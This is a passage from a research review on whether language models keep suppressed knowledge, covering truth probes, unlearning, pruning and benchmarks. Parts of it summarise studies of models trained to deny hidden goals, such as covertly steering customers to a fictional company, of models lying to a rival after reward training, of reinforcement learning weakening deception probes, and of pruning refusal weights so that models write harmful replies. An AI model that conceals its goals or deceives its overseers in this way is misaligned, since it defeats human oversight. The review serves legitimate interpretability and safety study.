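The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers. The probe beat the best output score for every model and every type of question, by 40 per cent on average, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. These were mostly obscure facts. Nobody had trained the models to withhold them, so a large gap between recognising an answer and producing it can exist without any penalty for producing it.

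Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) mostly answer no in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* They used 50 labelled questions to find a direction in the hidden states of each of 12 models, which had 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. They then compared the direction with the model's own choice among lettered options on three general-knowledge benchmarks. The model's choice scored higher in all 36 model-benchmark combinations, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. But the direction scored higher than another output score, based on the probability of the answer's text, in 34 of the 36.

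The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the model's hidden states usually held more information about whether an answer was correct than the probability of the model writing that answer did. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the model was asked to judge answers it was shown. Some of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore be knowledge the model would express if it were asked a better question.

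Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which involved common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit popular errors, the direction was more accurate than the model's output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. It had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B, and the researchers suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match the probe's results. Much larger models may therefore show little gap. A direction calculated from the answers alone, without the questions, was nearly as accurate, so the probe seems to respond mainly to whether the answer's text is true. The TruthfulQA directions were nearly at right angles to those from the other benchmarks, so a probe built from ordinary facts could miss the misconceptions a developer wants to suppress.

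Several other results make it risky to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of private knowledge. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for a model's output confidence removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output signals produced small gains in AUROC on multiple-choice questions, 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used a model's hidden states for a question to predict whether it would answer correctly, and did about as well with a different model's hidden states. They suspect that models often get the same questions right, which would hide any information specific to one of them.

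Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge. They identify a class of false outputs whose hidden states largely overlap with those of factual outputs. A famous myth could fall into this class, since it appears many times in the training data and the model can recall it as easily as a fact.

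### Detecting knowing falsehoods

A probe can also be useful when a model's statement conflicts with something else it has learned. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call a statement a knowing falsehood if the model believes it to be false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it in a neutral setting and abandons it only under pressure, or if the model needed to learn it to do well in training.

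They trained probes on 152,980 conversations in which the truth was plain from the context or was common knowledge. Their most powerful probe is itself a small transformer, which reads many tokens and six layers at once. After a model's answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". They then tried the probes in settings where the conversation alone does not reveal what the model believes:

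- **Answers changed by a hint.** The researchers kept only exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, and then supplied a hint pointing to a different answer. From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, the best probe was almost perfect at telling when the model had switched. So was a simple baseline that used the model's own probability of admitting it.
- **Political falsehoods.** They asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, and another model labelled the answers. In every model but the smallest, all four kinds of probe separated truthful from deceptive answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98.
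- **Hidden goals.** They used eight models trained to pursue a goal and deny having it. On five of the eight, the probe told false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997. The median over all eight was 0.908, against 0.913 for the model's own probability of admitting the goal.

The political test most closely resembles a suppressed misconception, except that these models avoid true statements instead of false ones. Its truthful and deceptive answers also differ in wording, so a probe might have detected style rather than truthfulness. The hidden-goal test is stricter because two models can deny the same goal in the same way when only one denial is false. A direct question did about as well as the probe, which is encouraging for anyone without access to a model's hidden states.

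For one of the eight models, the probe's readings depended heavily on context. The researchers trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With a business customer, the probe detected the false denials almost perfectly. With a customer on the free tier, the same model behaved normally and also denied the goal, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the probe detected only 2 per cent of the denials. A truth probe's reading on the brain myth in one prompt may likewise be a poor guide to its reading in another, such as a request to write as a motivational speaker.

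Under the definition in *Telling FIBS*, a knowing falsehood can be objectively true. Suppose a penalty taught a model to answer "virtually all of it" while everything else it had learned still favoured "ten per cent". Its correct answer could then count as a knowing falsehood, and a probe of this kind might flag it. If it did, the probe would directly show whether the penalty had only suppressed the false answer or had changed what the model takes to be true. The study did not test this.

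### Telling an assertion from a recital

A model could represent the brain myth as false and still mistake a report of it for an endorsement, so to discuss falsehoods safely, it also has to represent whether someone is asserting the claim. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet it makes no sense as an assertion, because asserting something presents it as one's own belief. The oddness goes away if the speaker is reading the first half from a worksheet, and so isn't asserting it.

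The researchers attributed 200 such sentences to a character called Robin and asked 12 models whether what Robin said made sense. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Nearly all ranked Moore's sentences between ordinary sentences and outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences mostly made no difference. When Robin was reading aloud in class and then adding a comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and by 40 points with it off. For ordinary sentences, the classroom setting added only 6 and 15 points. The models were therefore responding to what Robin was doing with the words, a difference that Geach said ordinary language has no regular sign for.

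The models were less consistent about why an assertion is acceptable. The researchers had each model rate what Robin might say in 12 situations, and separately rate which situation she was probably in, given what she said. When rating what she might say, most models followed the rule that one should assert only what one believes, even when the evidence points the other way. But when rating which situation she was in, they often attributed Moore's sentence to situations where, by their own ratings, she would never say it. With reasoning on, this happened in 27 to 58 per cent of those situations, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning traces, so they may have been applying a remembered rule about the paradox.

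Zheng and colleagues studied judgements about a fictional speaker and did not probe hidden states, so their results can't show that a model keeps its own assertions separate from its beliefs. The results do suggest that models can use context to tell an assertion from a recital. A penalty on false assertions would have to rely on that ability to spare discussion of falsehoods.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

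A probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's answers. To test for an effect, researchers change a hidden state along the truth direction and see whether the output changes.

Du and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B statements to label "TRUE" or "FALSE" and added or subtracted the truth direction as it processed them. On six sets of statements, this produced 61 to 83 per cent of the largest possible shift towards the opposite label. The model evidently uses something along that direction when it labels a statement.

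The effect on ordinary factual questions is much weaker. Ying and colleagues steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 questions and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth improved the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent on average. The general direction, which had worked well as a detector, lowered them by about 7 per cent. Steering mostly strengthened preferences the model already had and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one.

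Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found an even sharper split between what a model represents and what it says. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. A probe could still read the true bit from the model's final layer without error, but pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. A stronger push had more effect on a Qwen model. So even when a probe can read the truth from a model's hidden states, the model may not use that information to rebut a false claim.

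### Truth probes before and after training

Du and colleagues compared truth directions before and after ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On the assistant, a probe trained on the raw Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well as one trained on the assistant itself. The raw model's probe was right 95.9 per cent of the time on sentences about cities, compared with 94.7 per cent for the assistant's probe. On a mixed set of facts, the figures were 80.9 and 82.5 per cent. The direction associated with refusal changed, however, and the raw model's version had little effect on the assistant. This fits the idea that training can alter what a model will say without disturbing how it represents truth.

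Other kinds of truthfulness may be less stable. Ying and colleagues found that post-training made models represent flattering lies less like other falsehoods. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary statements detected flattering lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after. Jayabahu also cites work in which reinforcement learning reduced the average AUROC of deception probes to 0.376 on unfamiliar material, even though the training did not target the probes.

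None of these comparisons involved a penalty on a chosen list of false claims, so they bear on the brain myth only by analogy. A direct comparison would also need careful design, because a probe can fail while the information is still there. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either one, and its low score doesn't show that training the model inverted its representation of truth. Training the probe on both kinds of conversation raised the score to 1.000, although this also gave it about twice as many examples. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a truth probe for Qwen2.5-7B moved with whichever answer the model kept as a conversation went on, which also suggests that such probes can follow the answer.

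Retraining the probe can mislead as well. Jayabahu tried different instructions on an unchanged Llama model and got scores from 0.080 to 1.000 when he fitted a new probe each time. With a single fixed probe, every score was at least 0.875. A study of penalised misconceptions should therefore use both an old probe, fitted before the penalty, and a new one fitted after it:

| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
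|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model still separates the myth from the truth in much the same way. |
| Fails | Works | The information survives, but training has changed how the model represents it. |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can't find the distinction at that layer, though it may survive in another form or elsewhere in the model. |

Both probes would need training examples in which the model's usual answer is false. These examples should also include other misconceptions, because the TruthfulQA directions had little in common with those for ordinary facts. The test should cover denials and reports of the brain myth as well as the bare claim.

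## When training or pruning stops an output, what stays inside the model?

Preference training can make a model's replies less toxic without removing what produced the toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the inside of a small model, GPT-2, before and after preference training with DPO. In the original model, they found vectors among the weights that pushed the output towards toxic words whenever a hidden state activated them. DPO hardly changed these vectors. It made many small changes elsewhere, after which the hidden states mostly stopped activating the vectors. When the researchers made the vectors easier to activate, the toxic output came back.

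This was suppression without erasure, but Lee and colleagues studied toxic words rather than false claims, and they didn't test whether the model could still recognise or explain toxicity. Later studies have looked inside models trained to unlearn facts, and some have directly tested what those models understand.

### What unlearned models keep

Most probes answer a yes-or-no question about a hidden state, but *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses a more powerful kind that generates text. The researchers copied the final step of an unlearned model, which turns hidden states into token probabilities, and attached a copy to each layer. They trained each copy on 80 per cent of the questions and answers that unlearning was meant to remove, and tested it on the rest. One question, based on BBC news, asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned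 with NPO answered 2004, but a probe on one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005.

For most of the unlearning methods, tested on invented authors, news and hazardous biology, the probes recovered more than the models' replies revealed. On the biology questions, three methods nearly eliminated leakage in the replies, but the probes still recovered a substantial amount. Whether a model appears to have forgotten something can also depend on the probe. A fourth method, RMU, which scrambles hidden states directly, had done well against linear probes and beat NPO on multiple-choice questions, but the text-writing probe recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO model.

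A probe this flexible may also learn some of the answers during its own training. The invented-author test covers 20 authors with 20 questions each. If the researchers divided the training and test sets by question, as their description suggests, the probe was probably trained on other facts about the authors it was tested on. A probe trained on a model that never learned the facts would show how much this affects the results.

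The same paper's remedy is to train a model until such probes do badly. Even then, when the researchers sampled 64 replies to each question about the invented authors, the leakage score was 73.7, compared with 84.3 before any unlearning. Erasure seems hard to achieve even when a developer tries to.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, looked for the layers where unlearning acts. They translated the TOFU questions about invented authors into four more languages and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the facts. They then used DPO to train the models to give some form of "I don't know" instead of the right answer to questions on 1 per cent of the authors. For the same question, the hidden states before and after unlearning stayed closely aligned in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. The researchers take this to mean that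 the model still retrieves the answer internally but fails to output it.

That reading needs some caution because similar hidden states don't guarantee that a model is retrieving the same fact, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. A second analysis also found an earlier change for questions in Chinese, where the hidden states before and after unlearning formed separate groups by about layer 10.

Their better evidence comes from measuring how unlearning facts about a different set of authors shifts the hidden states, then subtracting that shift while the original unlearned model was answering. This restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma, whereas random shifts restored much less. Because the shift was measured on other authors, it probably didn't supply the missing answers. However, the researchers tuned its strength on the forgotten questions, so the figures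 are upper estimates.

Two of their other results concern languages, but they bear on the difference between asserting and discussing. A Qwen model taught the facts in English scored 11 out of 100 when asked in German. Telling it to reply in English raised the score by 61 points. The model could therefore retrieve the facts from a German question, and failed only when answering in German. Similarly, asking a model to report or rebut a claim might elicit knowledge that a direct question does not.

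The other result is less encouraging, because suppressing one kind of output badly damaged another that the training had not targeted. A model taught the facts in Turkish scored 99 when asked in Turkish and only 11 when asked in English. Unlearning the English questions cut its Turkish score to 44.

All these facts were new to the models, which learned them during a short period of fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues note that knowledge from pretraining may respond differently. A model would learn a famous misconception during pretraining.

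### A small network and a test for ignorance

*Hidden not Deleted* produces both suppression and something close to erasure in a network small enough to trace. The network compresses 16 numbers into four, then reconstructs all 16. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one of the 16, which they call B.

In one version, the part that does the compressing was frozen during training. Afterward, B's output was barely better than chance at indicating whether B was present (AUROC 0.505). Resetting a single number in the output step to its old value raised the AUROC to 0.815. The information about B was still there, but below the threshold at which the output responds.

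In another version, training could also change the compressing part. Resetting the same number then had no effect, and the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe still scored 0.722, down from 0.931, but a little added noise lowered its score to 0.502. So what remains depends heavily on which weights training can change. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model usually changes the earlier layers too.

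The researchers also trained the network on only the 15 outputs they wanted to keep, with no penalty on B. B's contribution to the compressed numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, because B interfered with the other outputs and contributed nothing to them. Retain examples can therefore help remove the suppressed information if producing them doesn't require it. Reporting or rebutting the brain myth requires information about the myth, so retain examples of those kinds should help preserve it.

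Some of these networks stored B and another feature, A, in exactly opposite directions. Deleting B's direction from the compressed numbers more than doubled the error on A, while suppressing B's output left A unharmed. These results can't establish whether a language model stores a myth and its rebuttal in similarly overlapping ways. If it does, erasing the myth could damage the rebuttal more than suppressing the myth's output would.

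Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to detect suppressed knowledge without extracting it. They took a model's hidden state for a question, such as one about Harry Potter, and subtracted its hidden state for the same question with the identifying details replaced. The difference should reflect what the model knows about the subject. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows a lot and scatter if it knows nothing.

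In ten models, all nine measures separated 96 questions about Harry Potter from 100 about TOFU's invented authors. Ignorance of those authors may not explain the whole gap, because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so its 100 questions must cover at least five unrelated people.

Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models. After gradient ascent, a Llama 3 model's replies had no measurable overlap with the right answers, yet its hidden-state differences clustered almost as tightly as before. Across the unlearned models, knowledge tended to be easier to recover with examples in the prompt when the clustering was tighter, a moderate correlation of about 0.5. For two other recovery methods, more scatter was associated with more recovery, though on different measures of scatter. The researchers suggest a reason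 for this reversal but haven't tested it. Their method also detects familiarity with a subject, which doesn't show that the model knows a particular claim about it is false.

Retraining can also bring back much of what unlearning or pruning suppressed.

### Information that a model cannot use

The mathematical support that *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives for leftover information concerns a single direction, v, in the space of hidden states. Suppose that a hidden state's position along v depends on the meaning of the answer, plus some random noise. If moving along v raises every logit by the same amount, softmax cancels the change and the output stays as it was. A number ε measures how far the real effect departs from this, so when ε is small, the output hardly responds to v. The paper proves two bounds:

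information about the answer in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N ÷ τ²)

information about the answer in the output, once the prompt is known ≤ ε² × Var

Var is the variance of the positions that different meanings take along v, N is a related measure of their spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise. If the positions follow a bell curve with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1, the hidden state carries at least half a bit. When ε is 0.1, the output adds at most 0.014 bits to what the prompt reveals.

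The assumptions are strong. The noise has to follow a bell curve and be independent of both the prompt and the answer. But a model computes its hidden state from the preceding text without any randomness, so strictly speaking there is no such noise. The hidden-state bound also assumes that different meanings have different positions along v, which is most of what we would want to prove, and that those positions vary continuously. For a label with only two values, such as true and false, N is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

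The two bounds aren't quite comparable, because the output bound excludes information revealed by the prompt and the hidden-state bound includes it. Together they describe how suppression could happen without erasure, but the evidence that it does happen comes from the probes.

The theorem also implies that leftover information may not support discussion. The information is hidden because the model's final step is insensitive to the direction v. That step uses the same weights for every text, so if the brain myth lay only along v, it would have no effect on any reply, whether the reply asserted the myth, reported it or rebutted it. To discuss the myth, the model would have to move the information into another direction when the context called for discussion.

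When a probe recovers a forgotten answer from a model's hidden states, that doesn't show that the model can do the same, because the probe had training that the model did not. In the invented-author test, the text-writing probes were trained on 320 of the forgotten answers to turn hidden states into words. Their success shows that the answer can be recovered from the hidden state, but the model's own layers may not recover it.

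Discussing a falsehood also requires several pieces of information, and a probe can find one of them even if training has damaged the rest. A model that has kept them all can still refuse to answer. The more direct approach is to suppress an output and then ask the model to do the other tasks.

### Removing production and testing understanding

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this for harmful requests. They asked whether writing a harmful reply depends on the same weights as recognising and explaining harm. Their method resembles the study of patients with brain injuries. They set selected weights to zero, which is called pruning, and checked which abilities survived:

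1. They collected replies to 412 harmful requests from a copy of the model whose refusals they had disabled.
2. They scored every weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on those replies. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.04 scores −0.02. Setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.02 and make the harmful replies less likely. The most negative scores therefore mark the weights that contribute most to harmful replies.
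3. They scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions and replies, ignoring plus and minus signs this time, and protected the most important ones.
4. They set to zero the weights that ranked high for harmful replies and were not on the protected list.

The procedure removed about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights. In a model with eight billion, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000.

Orgad and colleagues tested the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They graded harmful replies from 0 to 1, and a high grade required specific, relevant information as well as a willingness to help. To test understanding, they preceded each request with "Is this harmful?" or an instruction to analyse why the request was harmful. Refusals would have hidden what the models could do, so the researchers often wrote the first few words of the reply and let the model continue,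 which is called prefilling. All the figures below except those for trivia come from prefilled replies.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After pruning | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
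| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

After pruning, the models almost stopped producing harmful replies but could mostly still explain and detect harmful content. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Pruning weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech, so the models seem to use some of the same weights for all of them.

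Understanding did suffer, though. Llama labelled nearly a third of harmless requests as harmful. A fact-checking model that made the same error would call nearly a third of true statements myths and would be too unreliable to use.

The researchers also pruned the weights behind refusal. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 85 per cent to 6 or 11 per cent, depending on the pruning method, and it readily wrote harmful replies. Pruning the weights behind harmful replies instead eliminated those replies but left refusals intact. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is good evidence that two abilities depend on different parts, because if one were simply more fragile, it would not survive damage that removed the other.

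Refusal is a poor measure of understanding. Without its refusal weights, Llama labelled 39 or 63 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen2.5-14B identified only 18 or 63 per cent of the harmful ones. One pruned version of Qwen could still write harmful replies fluently, but its output said that a request about pirating software was harmful because "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates.

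Production and explanation were less cleanly separated. The researchers could remove production from Llama and keep explanation, but they did not manage the reverse. When they pruned the weights behind explanation, the quality of Llama's explanations fell from 4.6 to 1.2, and its harmful replies also disappeared. Its writing about harmful requests became incoherent, although it answered trivia as well as before. In Qwen, pruning the weights behind explanation lowered explanation quality to 3.7 and raised the harmfulness of prefilled replies from 0.17 to 0.51.

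The models also differed in their detection of harmful requests. The researchers could remove it selectively in Qwen but not in Llama, where trivia accuracy and coherence declined along with it. The pruned Qwen model labelled none of the harmful requests as harmful, yet its explanations of why they were harmful scored 4.5 out of 5. The prompt for those explanations had already stated that the requests were harmful. A test of whether a model can rebut the brain myth should therefore not include the question of why the myth is false, because that wording reveals that it is false.

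The sets of weights for production, refusal, explanation and detection hardly overlapped. Any two sets shared less than 3.3 per cent of their combined weights. Pruning one set could still disturb another ability, so separate weights do not guarantee independent abilities.

### Able but unwilling

Without prefilling, the pruned models barely discussed harm. Pruning raised Qwen2.5-14B's refusal rate from 1 to 99 per cent for requests for an explanation, and from zero to 91 per cent for the yes-or-no question. Llama refused half of the requests for an explanation before pruning and all of them afterwards.

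Whether these models could still discuss harm depends on how one counts a refusal. Makovska and Fletcher, in their tests of political narratives, count it as a failure, which is reasonable for a model that people will use. By that standard, pruning had almost eliminated explanation. Prefilling, in which the researchers supplied the opening of an expected explanation, showed that much of the ability remained, although the opening gave the model some help. That finding matters to a developer deciding whether to repair the model or retrain it. A study of misconceptions should report results both with and without prefilling.

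Refusal does not explain why the pruned models produce little harmful content. They still produced little when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and wrote the start of the reply for them. They often wrote gibberish instead, such as a single letter repeated over and over. Gibberish may be acceptable when the pruning targets instructions for poisoning someone, but not when it targets a misconception.

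The researchers describe refusal as a gate in front of other abilities, and its location in the model fits that description. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had as much effect as pruning them throughout the model. Pruning the weights that produce harmful replies did not have its full effect when limited to any consecutive quarter of the layers, and in the two Qwen models even half of the layers were not enough.

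Pruning also affected related subjects. Models learn to refuse some financial questions, such as those about insider trading. After pruning, Llama refused 70 per cent of harmless requests for financial advice, up from 2 per cent. Qwen2.5-14B usually answered, but it apologised in 73 per cent of cases, up from none. Removing a myth about the brain could similarly make a model refuse or apologise when asked about true claims, especially if the developer had also trained it to refuse questions about the myth.

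### What preference training adds

Orgad and colleagues found that harmful output was much easier to prune from models that had gone through safety training. When they started the reply for the model and allowed trivia accuracy to fall by at most 5 percentage points, pruning removed 47.5 per cent of harmful output from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 92.2 per cent from the assistant version.

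The researchers could compare stages of OLMo-3-7B's training because a copy of the model was saved at each one. This time they started the model's reply for it and also disabled refusal, and they allowed a loss of 10 points. Pruning removed 38.5 per cent of harmful production after fine-tuning on good examples. That rose to 94.1 per cent after the next stage, DPO, and 95.6 per cent after reinforcement learning. Pruning removed 39.7 per cent in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training.

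Preference training therefore seems to do more than add refusals. Lee and colleagues found that it routed hidden states around the toxic vectors, and Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that it also concentrates the production of harmful replies in weights that matter little for other tasks. But those results come from comparing existing models, and each later copy of OLMo had received more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment is needed to isolate the cause. Model size also mattered, since they could not separate harmful production from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion.

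If preference training had the same effect on falsehoods, training a model to prefer true answers might make its false assertions easier to remove without damaging its ability to discuss them. None of these experiments tested that.

### Would a false claim separate in the same way?

One reason to doubt this is that developers had trained the models to refuse all of the harmful requests, even though the requests came from different subjects. That shared training may be why weights chosen from malware examples also affected hate speech. By contrast, a model that states the brain myth is answering a harmless question as it would any other, and it may recall the myth through the same process it uses to recall facts.

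In a control experiment, Orgad and colleagues tested whether their pruning method could isolate any given ability by applying it to factual knowledge. They scored the weights on the models' own answers to 1,000 trivia questions, then pruned varying numbers of the weights that contributed most. In all three models, harmful production declined roughly in step with trivia accuracy, even though pruning for harmful production had spared trivia accuracy. They conclude that factual recall relies on general-purpose weights that other behaviour also needs.

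If a model recalls misconceptions the same way it recalls facts, removing the weights behind the misconceptions could cause widespread damage. For example, removing a myth about the brain could also make the model unable to answer correctly about the brain or say who believes the myth.

The control differs from that case, however, because it targeted recall of trivia in general, whereas a developer would want to remove particular claims. A narrower target might separate better. Using harmful replies to measure damage also made a clean separation unlikely. Those replies earn a high grade only if they contain specific information, so a model that has lost many facts will score lower even if nothing else has changed. The experiment also did not test whether a model that could no longer state a fact could still recognise it, which is the comparison that matters for discussing falsehoods.

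The same method could test misconceptions directly. Researchers would prune assertions of many popular myths while protecting text that reports, explains or rebuts those myths, along with ordinary instructions. Without such a test, the trivia control is more relevant to the brain myth than the harm results are, and it gives less reason to expect that a developer could remove the assertion without also damaging the model's ability to discuss the myth.

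## After a false claim is unlearned, can the model still recognise and describe it?

Developers who want to remove a misconception are more likely to fine-tune a model with an unlearning loss than to prune it. A natural test for side effects is to ask the unlearned model whether the claim is true, who believes it and why. Hardly anyone has done this, and a model can score better on the standard unlearning benchmarks by failing such questions.

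### When failure counts as success

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark of invented authors. Its main measure begins with a truth ratio, which is calculated for each question by dividing the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a correct one, after adjusting for length. Suppose a model gives an adjusted probability of 0.6 to a sentence saying that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and an average of 0.15 to similar sentences naming other genres. The ratio is 0.25, so the model evidently favours the right genre. For a model whose training data never mentioned her, the ratio would usually be much closer to 1.

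They then compare the unlearned model's ratios for all the forgotten authors with those of a model that never trained on them. A statistical test gives the forget quality, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models' ratios followed the same distribution. A high value counts as good forgetting.

The score does not distinguish ignorance from other reasons for not answering. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a model that refuses, or that assigns low probability to every answer, gets a high forget quality even if other prompts would recover the information. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the result also depends heavily on which wording of the correct answer researchers use. *Position* criticises some later studies for dropping the comparison model and treating any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

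TOFU has a second score, model utility, which combines nine measurements on other invented authors, real authors and world facts. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make a model unlearn 5 per cent of the invented authors, the damage was greater on topics closer to those authors. Answers about the other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors got somewhat worse, and those about world facts hardly changed. Neither TOFU score measures whether the model can still discuss the authors it unlearned.

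Loss of recognition is the explicit goal of unlearning on the WMDP benchmark, which consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions (as counted in *TULIP*, 2026) on hazardous biology, computer security and chemistry. Success means that accuracy falls to 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among four options, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stays high. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reduced a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. But the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The researchers warn that unlearning can harm defenders as much as attackers, because both need much of the same knowledge.

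Fact-checkers, like defenders, need the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. If a benchmark like WMDP covered misconceptions, with questions such as "Which of these is a popular myth about the brain?", a model that answered at random would get the best possible unlearning score.

Very different replies can also receive low scores. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of severe cardiovascular risks. A model invented a description of the drug after unlearning with one method, and produced a string of repeated tokens after unlearning with another, NPO. Neither reply would help someone who had heard that Vioxx was safe and wanted to know what happened.

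### Two political narratives

The LENS tests, which Makovska and Fletcher designed for political narratives, come closer to the question because they use attributed prompts and count refusals as failures. Besides the story that NATO expansion forced Russia into war, they targeted one in which the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it when convenient. They used four models of roughly 12 billion parameters, in up to four languages each, and four kinds of prompt:

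- **Direct:** explain why NATO expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine.
- **Attributed:** some commentators claim this, so what is the logic of their claim?
- **Contrastive:** compare this explanation with one that emphasises Russia's own decision.
- **Abstract:** alliance A expands near B, and B attacks C. Describe the causal story.

The researchers collected each model's answers to direct prompts. For the forget set, an annotator picked the answers that gave the narrative the most credibility. The researchers then trained the models with gradient ascent, two versions of it that add retain examples, and negative preference optimization (NPO). They did not supply better answers or tell the models to refuse.

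Too little training left the narrative in place and too much broke the model, so the researchers saved a copy every ten steps to find a good stopping point. They scored each copy by multiplying the relative fall in the number of answers that reproduced the narrative by the square of the share of answers that were usable. For example, if 40 of 50 answers reproduced the narrative before training, and afterwards 10 did and 5 were unusable, the score would be 0.75 × 0.9², or about 0.61.

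The table pools results from the selected copies. The original report gives the drops in absolute and relative terms, and the "before" and "after" figures were calculated from those by division.

| Narrative and prompt | Answers labelled as reproducing it, before | After | Relative fall | Degraded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, direct | 66% | 17% | 74% | 13.6% |
| NATO, attributed | 69% | 23% | 66% | 12.4% |
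| NATO, contrastive | 44% | 13% | 70% | 8.1% |
| Taiwan, direct | 57% | 13% | 77% | 3.5% |
| Taiwan, attributed | 55% | 18% | 68% | 1.5% |
| Taiwan, contrastive | 29% | 12% | 58% | 2.0% |

On average, suppression extended to prompts outside the training set, but the results varied widely. All four methods nearly stopped Qwen from repeating the Taiwan narrative in Simplified Chinese, but they made it repeat the narrative more often in Traditional Chinese, from 64 of 150 answers to between 88 and 103.

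The share of degraded answers understates the damage, because the software checks for empty, unfinished or repetitive text but not for whether a sentence makes sense. For the NATO narrative in English, it flagged none of Gemma's 150 answers after NPO. Yet when asked directly why NATO expansion forced Russia into conflict, this model replied, "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to." Only readers who already know the argument can guess what this means.

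The training also made some models worse at predicting text it was supposed to leave alone. Makovska and Fletcher measured perplexity on a fixed set of retained answers, for which lower is better. In one English test, a model called Lapa almost stopped reproducing the NATO narrative, but its perplexity rose from about 1.4 to 153. TAIDE-Gemma received a perfect suppression score for Taiwan, but its perplexity rose from about 1.9 to 220. Little of this damage showed up in multiple-choice tests, where no selected English model lost more than two percentage points on MMLU. Gradient difference did much better in two cases. In one of them, with Gemma and Taiwan, it cut reproduction from 57 answers to 1, and perplexity rose only from 1.5 to 1.7.

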